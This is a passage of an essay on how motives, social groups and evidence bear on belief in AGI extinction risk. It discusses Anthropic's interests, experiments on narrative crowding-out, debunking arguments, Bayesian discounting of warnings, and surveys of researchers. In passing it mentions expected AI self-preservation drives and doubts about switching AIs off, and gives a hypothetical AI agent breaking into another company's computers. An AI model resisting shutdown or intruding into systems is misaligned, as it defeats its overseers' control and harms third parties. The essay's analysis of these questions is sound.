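Anthropic's political positions have also hurt its business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company expects its views on safety to attract more scrutiny and perhaps unfair treatment by regulators. It tells investors that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the military use them for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic accepted a large commercial loss over limits on its technology, though that dispute wasn't about extinction.

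Anthropic's interests are hardest to separate from its stated fears when the proposal is a slowdown that binds everyone. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone, because it expects to lose to its rivals if it does. If everyone slowed down together, whoever was ahead would stay ahead. But Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and Mills notes that some of its contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. A mild slowdown might therefore protect its position, while the long halt that MIRI wants could ruin the company. If Anthropic ever campaigned for the long halt, nobody could reasonably attribute that to commercial self-interest.

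### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Researchers have tested Lennard's claim more directly than the others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. If fear of extinction crowds out other worries, people who read about catastrophe should have cared less about bias and lost jobs.

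Headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but their concern about present harms persisted. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi concluded that public debate need not be an "either-or" choice between the two.

The experiments are good evidence of how ordinary readers feel shortly after seeing some headlines. They can't show the effect of months of coverage in which extinction fills the front page and stories about biased software never appear, leaving readers unaware of a problem they might otherwise worry about.

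In autumn 2026, two months after Coxon's posts, Americans voted on 41 local and state measures about data centres, which provided a rough test of longer exposure. Stan reports that they rejected the data centres in 40. If the executives meant to take people's minds off data centres, they failed badly. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised both data centres and AI systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Voters' dislike of AI seems to have added to their dislike of data centres.

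A weaker version of Lennard's argument also has some support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public campaigns, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. A company that wanted a passive public might therefore prefer its critics to talk about extinction. But the study predates September 2026, when a warning about extinction led senators to promise legislation within days.

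Hoes and Gilardi's results also leave out the people for whom attention is scarcest. A voter can worry about extinction and biased software on the same afternoon, but the limits in Hilgartner and Bosk's model apply to institutions such as legislative committees and research councils. Someone could look for crowding out there by counting hearings and grants on each subject before and after the warnings became prominent, but the answer might depend on what they counted. Suppose a committee held 10 hearings on AI in one year, 8 of them about present harms. The next year, alarmed by talk of extinction, it held 30, of which 12 were about present harms:

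8 ÷ 10 = 80%, then 12 ÷ 30 = 40%

The share of the committee's time given to present harms would have halved, even though it had spent 50% more time on them. A research council with a fixed budget for AI couldn't increase its total spending in the same way, so each new grant for work on extinction would leave less money for everything else.

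## What a believer's motives show about the belief

Even if a critic proved that Anthropic profits from every warning about extinction, the chance that a superintelligence would kill people would be the same, because that chance depends on the machines and on how people build and control them. Concluding from the profits alone that there is no danger would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

In an essay of the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis mocked the habit of dismissing a belief by explaining why someone holds it. He invented Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his mother dismiss his father's point about triangles by telling him that he only says it because he is a man. Bulver learns that instead of refuting an opponent, you can assume he is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis answered that you have to check whether the belief is true first. If a man believes he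 has a lot of money in the bank, you can find out whether that is wishful thinking by adding up his accounts, but not by studying his psychology. It is worth asking what misled him only if the total is wrong.

Still, the origin of a belief sometimes does matter. You look at a clock, see that it shows noon and believe that it is noon. A friend then tells you that the clock stopped yesterday. It may be noon all the same, but you have lost your reason for thinking so. This is a debunking argument: an argument that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Applied to AGI risk, it goes like this:

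1. Some cause, such as a salary, produced a person's belief that AGI is dangerous.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not AGI was dangerous.
3. The person has no other good reason for the belief.
4. So the belief is unjustified.

Even if social motives explain why people believe AGI is dangerous, it may still be dangerous. A motive can also make a belief depend on the facts. An engineer may believe a bridge is unsafe only because an insurer paid him to inspect it, but if the insurer pays for correct answers, his belief still depends on the state of the bridge. And a belief with a foolish origin can acquire good support later. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and chemists have since measured the ring.

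### What each kind of explanation can supply

The explanations of AGI worry differ in how much of this argument they support.

| Kind of explanation | Did this cause produce the belief? | Would it have done so anyway? | Does the person lack other good reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological: a pleasing puzzle, esteem, a heroic role | Interviews and life histories can show this for particular people | Probably, if the pleasure is in the puzzle; less clearly, if admirers check the arguments | Cannot show this |
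| Religious: habits of thought about the end of the world | Resemblance suggests it, but there could be other causes | Probably, as the long record of failed prophecies suggests | Cannot show this |
| Financial: grants, salaries, company profits | Only if the belief came after the money or the prospect of it | Depends on whether the payer wants warnings or accurate answers | Cannot show this |

The last column is the same in every row because nothing about a person's childhood, friends or bank account can show that they lack a good argument. To find out whether they have one, a critic has to examine the arguments about AI, a step the debunking argument seemed to make unnecessary.

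When donors fund researchers who are already worried about AGI, the money didn't cause the researchers' beliefs, so it gives no reason to call those beliefs unjustified. It can, however, undermine the belief of a newspaper reader who thinks AGI must be dangerous because so many experts write about it. The donors would have increased the number of articles whether or not they were right about the danger, so that number is weak evidence that AGI is dangerous.

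### How much to discount a warning

Most people can't assess the technical arguments and have to rely on experts, so for them an expert's motives do matter. The rule Alexander applied to arguments also works for warnings. A person multiplies their starting odds that the danger is real by how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose you start with a 10% probability that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert would warn you with probability 0.9 if it was real and 0.3 if it wasn't. She warns you:

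(1 ÷ 9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 1 ÷ 3, or a probability of 25%

The table compares her with an expert whose employer pays him to warn, and with one who would lose money or friends by warning. It also gives the probability you should reach if the expert could warn you but doesn't.

| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Your estimate after a warning | Your estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
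| Disinterested | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| Paid to warn | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11.1% | 5.3% |
| Loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 52.6% | 5.5% |

The paid expert's warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it still raises your estimate slightly. A motive to warn weakens the warning as evidence of danger, but doesn't make it evidence of safety. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the expert were more likely to warn when there was no danger. A company might behave this way if it talked freely about imaginary dangers and hid real ones. If it warned with probability 0.3 when the danger was real and 0.6 when it wasn't, its warning would lower your estimate from 10% to about 5%. Anyone who takes talk of extinction as a sign that AI is harmless is assuming that AI companies behave something like this, and would need evidence that they do.

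You can nearly stop worrying if the disinterested expert says nothing. You learn much less from the silence of an expert who would lose by warning, since he would keep quiet about a real danger half the time. The silence of machine learning researchers in the years when their colleagues laughed at the subject was therefore weak evidence that they saw nothing to fear.

The probabilities in the table are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. In medicine, reviewers have compared company-sponsored drug trials with other trials, but nobody has a similar figure for how often safety researchers would warn of catastrophe if there were nothing to fear. A cynic who chooses 0.8 and an admirer who chooses 0.3 have each assumed most of what they want to prove. Real people also fit the categories badly. Kokotajlo was willing to lose his OpenAI shares, which puts him close to the expert who loses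 by warning, but he has since earned his living from the subject.

Numbers of experts help only if the experts think separately. If ten people paid to warn had each reached their view independently, you could multiply the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 ten times over:

(1 ÷ 9) × 1.125^10 ≈ 0.36, or a probability of about 27%

That is slightly better than one disinterested expert. But if all ten were repeating the same book, their warnings would count for little more than one, and your estimate should stay near 11%. A long list of signatures from people who share a source is therefore weaker evidence than a short list of people who reached the same conclusion independently.

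Listeners don't need to discount a claim for the speaker's motives when they can check it themselves. A valid proof is still valid if the mathematician took a bribe to write it. If investigators can confirm that an AI agent broke into another company's computers, it doesn't matter who profits from the news.

### Explaining both sides

People who explain belief in AGI risk by money or religion often don't explain disbelief, as if it were what anyone would think after looking at the facts. But disbelief has possible motives too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Engineers like to think well of the systems they build, and hardly anyone wants to expect an early death.

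*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Yampolskiy has built much of his reputation on the dangers of AI. LeCun gave his figure in 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. If Yampolskiy's interests are a reason to give his estimate less weight, then LeCun's interests are a reason to give LeCun's estimate less weight too.

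In the 1970s, the sociologist David Bloor turned this kind of even-handedness into a rule. Earlier sociologists of science had mostly used bias to explain mistakes, such as phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. They thought true theories needed no such explanation, because scientists had found out how things were. Bloor demanded symmetry, which means explaining true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. He also wanted sociologists to apply their methods to themselves. For example, a scholar who exposes AI companies' motives may gain readers and promotion by doing so, and an account of the AGI debate that followed Bloor's rules would mention that.

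Symmetry doesn't imply that both sides are equally likely to be right. Astronomers and astrologers both needed patrons, but the astronomers' predictions were better. Critics of Bloor's approach, including the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont, objected that it neglected the main reason scientists accept a theory, its survival of tests against nature. The symmetry rule is useful if evidence is included among the causes of belief. One can then ask both worriers and sceptics what they gain by their view, whom they listen to and what they have seen AI do.

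Steve Woolgar, another sociologist of science, found a subtler kind of unfairness while teaching a course on social problems in Montreal around 1980. Sociologists of the time often pointed out that attitudes to marijuana had changed although the drug itself had not. They concluded that society, rather than the drug, had determined whether people saw a problem. Woolgar and his colleague Dorothy Pawluch noticed that this conclusion depended on the claim that the drug was unchanged, which the sociologists treated as plain fact even though they treated other people's claims about marijuana as social products.

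Woolgar and Pawluch called this "ontological gerrymandering" in a 1985 paper. A writer draws the boundary between what is open to doubt and what is real wherever it suits the argument, as a political party might draw electoral boundaries to suit itself. *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?* (Puddephatt, 2021) describes it as treating some people's claims as socially constructed while making realist claims about the conditions those people disagree over.

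In the AGI debate, a critic might argue that AI is no more dangerous than it was in 2020, that people are much more afraid of it, and that hype must therefore explain the fear. This argument assumes that the danger hasn't grown, which is doubtful because AI has changed far more than marijuana did. Comparing American liberals, who grew more worried about extinction, with conservatives, who didn't, avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about how dangerous AI is.

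Lennard's article in The Intercept draws this kind of boundary between two harms. She analyses extinction as a story convenient for executives, but treats the damage AI does today as real. She may be right about both. But a data centre company could just as easily say that the fuss about electricity bills is a story convenient for local politicians. Answering the company would take evidence about the bills. The fault in gerrymandering is leaving the boundary undefended, and a writer can correct it by giving evidence for whatever they treat as fact.

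People who fear AGI do the same thing when they call their opponents deniers, as Yampolskiy does in the title of his paper *AI Risk Denialism*. The word "denialism" suits people who reject something already established, but someone who doubts that superintelligence will kill everyone is rejecting a forecast.

Interests can also be wrongly exempted from scrutiny. In 1981 Woolgar complained that Bloor's approach treated scientific knowledge as a social product but took for granted the interests that were supposed to explain it. Critics of AI companies make the same mistake if they assume that OpenAI's interest in regulation is obvious, even though the company's own leaders have backed opposite policies.

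Puddephatt gives the usual remedy, which is to treat every party's claims as putative, meaning they may or may not be true. Woolgar recommends a "strident agnosticism", which involves continually asking whether things could be otherwise. He expects the objection that this does nothing about real problems such as environmental crises, and replies that conventional sociology hasn't solved those either. Agnosticism suits a historian of the dispute, but it is less useful to a legislator who has to vote on a bill to pause AI, because abstaining also affects what happens.

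### The same charge against climate scientists

People who reject climate science often say that climate scientists exaggerate global warming to win grants, much as Andreessen says that some researchers are "paid to be doomers". The charge against climate scientists has some truth in it, since governments would pay for less climate research if nobody thought that warming mattered. But it fails as a debunking argument because there are plenty of other good reasons to believe in the warming. Physicists worked out in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, long before there were grants for climate research. Thermometers, satellites and shrinking glaciers have since confirmed that the planet is getting warmer.

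Climate science also had a researcher whose backers might have preferred a different answer. The physicist Richard Muller doubted some of the evidence for warming and set up a team to check the temperature records. A foundation of Charles Koch, whose family company made much of its fortune in oil, provided part of the funding. The team confirmed the warming in 2011, and the next year Muller wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause. His conclusion deserved extra weight for the same reason that a warning does when it comes from the expert in the table who loses by giving it.

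Oil companies had a much larger financial motive to deny global warming than scientists had to raise alarm about it. From the late 1970s, Exxon's own scientists made accurate forecasts of warming, but the company later spread doubt in public. Anyone who judged the matter by who was paid would have had to discount both sides, and would still have needed temperature measurements to decide which was right.

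The climate case shows that "they say it for the grants" can lead people to dismiss a true warning, but it doesn't show that the warning about AGI is true. The most important difference between the two is the evidence. Climate scientists can compare their forecasts with decades of measurements, and nearly all of them agree that people are warming the planet. Nobody has measurements of a superintelligence, and AI researchers disagree about the risk. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, much as scepticism about climate science delayed action, though he adds that undue alarm could also do harm. The comparison is reasonable as a warning about the harm delay might do. But people who use it to suggest that doubters of AGI risk are as unreasonable as doubters of global warming are assuming a degree of proof that the case for AGI risk doesn't have.

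### Whether the worry belongs to one subculture

Ten warnings from one group of friends are much weaker evidence than ten from strangers, so it matters whether fear of AGI is confined to rationalists and effective altruists. If it is, we would expect most AI researchers outside those circles to be unworried.

The largest survey on this point, now dated, was done in 2023, when Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Field, roughly 40% of those who answered gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. That share of 2,778 people would be about 1,100, nearly three times the number who worked full time on AI safety in 2022, so most of them must have had ordinary jobs in AI.

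Field's own survey is newer and focuses more on reasons, but it is far smaller. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about 16% worked in industry and about 9% were safety researchers. The table shows the share who agreed with some of his statements and each group's average rating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

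| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
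| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers can't account for the 77%. About 85 of the 111 agreed that researchers should be concerned. Even if ten of those were safety researchers, most of the others agreed too:

(85 − 10) ÷ (111 − 10) ≈ 74%

But it is easy to agree that somebody should be concerned about a risk, and many people who did so weren't very concerned themselves. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Academics and people in industry leaned slightly towards agreeing that the risks are overstated, while safety researchers firmly disagreed. So some concern is common across the profession, but strong concern is much more common among safety researchers.

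Nine in ten of the people Field emailed didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. If everyone who didn't answer was unconcerned, the share who thought researchers should be concerned would be 85 out of 1,090, or about 8%. The true share is probably much higher, but the survey can't show how much. Field also had support from a fellowship programme in AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from it. But 43% of his respondents gave the answer such a sponsor would least like, which is a reason not to discount his results because of that support.

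He also asked how well people knew some ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, yet half expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation. Many of those who expected this must therefore not have studied the literature that made the argument famous, although they could have picked up the idea from films or the news.

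People who knew these ideas better were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from ignorance of the research. A critic could look at the same figures and say that people who read a subculture's literature absorb its fears. It is also possible that people read about a danger because they already worry about it. The link is weak in any case. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers:

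(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05

An experiment could separate these possibilities, and Field ran a small one. He randomly assigned participants one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. This is weak evidence against the idea that the literature converts people easily. Only 87 participants got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes' reading is very different from years on a forum.

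### How often each side explains the other

People who argue face to face about the danger of AGI seldom explain worry about it by status or religion, though many essays do. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used three language models to extract the arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and writers. The 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. For extinction and similar risks, it catalogues each side's chains of reasoning, including explanations of why other people hold the opposite view.

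| Explanation of the other side | Who gives it | Chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction and culture have taught people to expect a robot takeover | Optimists | 2 |
| Prominent men fear a machine that would be smarter than they are | Optimists | 1 |
| Belief in doom resembles a new religion | Optimists | 1 |
| Complacency, denial or motivated thinking hides the danger | Pessimists | 6 |

Motives are the subject of 4 of the 101 chains listed for the optimists and 6 of the 115 listed for the pessimists, or about one in twenty on each side. The figures depend on what counts as a motive. Four more optimistic chains concern the harm that fear of doom does, including the point that people can use this fear to control regulation. Some of the pessimists' six are about ordinary complacency, which isn't really a motive.

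To find out what the two sides disagreed about, Truong and colleagues compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, 9,182 pairs in all, and traced each contradiction back to its starting points. Of the underlying disagreements, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

One of the pairs is LeCun and Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that developers can add safeguards as they go and use well-behaved AIs against any that go wrong. Yampolskiy replies that a system that keeps changing itself can't be guaranteed safe, and that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. Experiments and the passage of time, rather than Meta's share price or Yampolskiy's book sales, can help us decide whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up.

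These results call for caution. Language models did the sorting, and earlier work by members of the same team found that such models tend to attribute too many disagreements to beliefs about causes. A guest who spends three hours with a courteous host may also be less likely to accuse opponents of vanity than someone writing an essay alone. Above all, the method records only what people say, and a motive can influence which forecast a person finds believable without appearing in the transcript.

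Across all the AI topics in the interviews, speakers from industry were less likely than others to be pessimistic. One would expect this from their financial interests, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry is the main source of pessimism. But optimists are also more likely to take jobs building AI, so selection alone may explain the difference.
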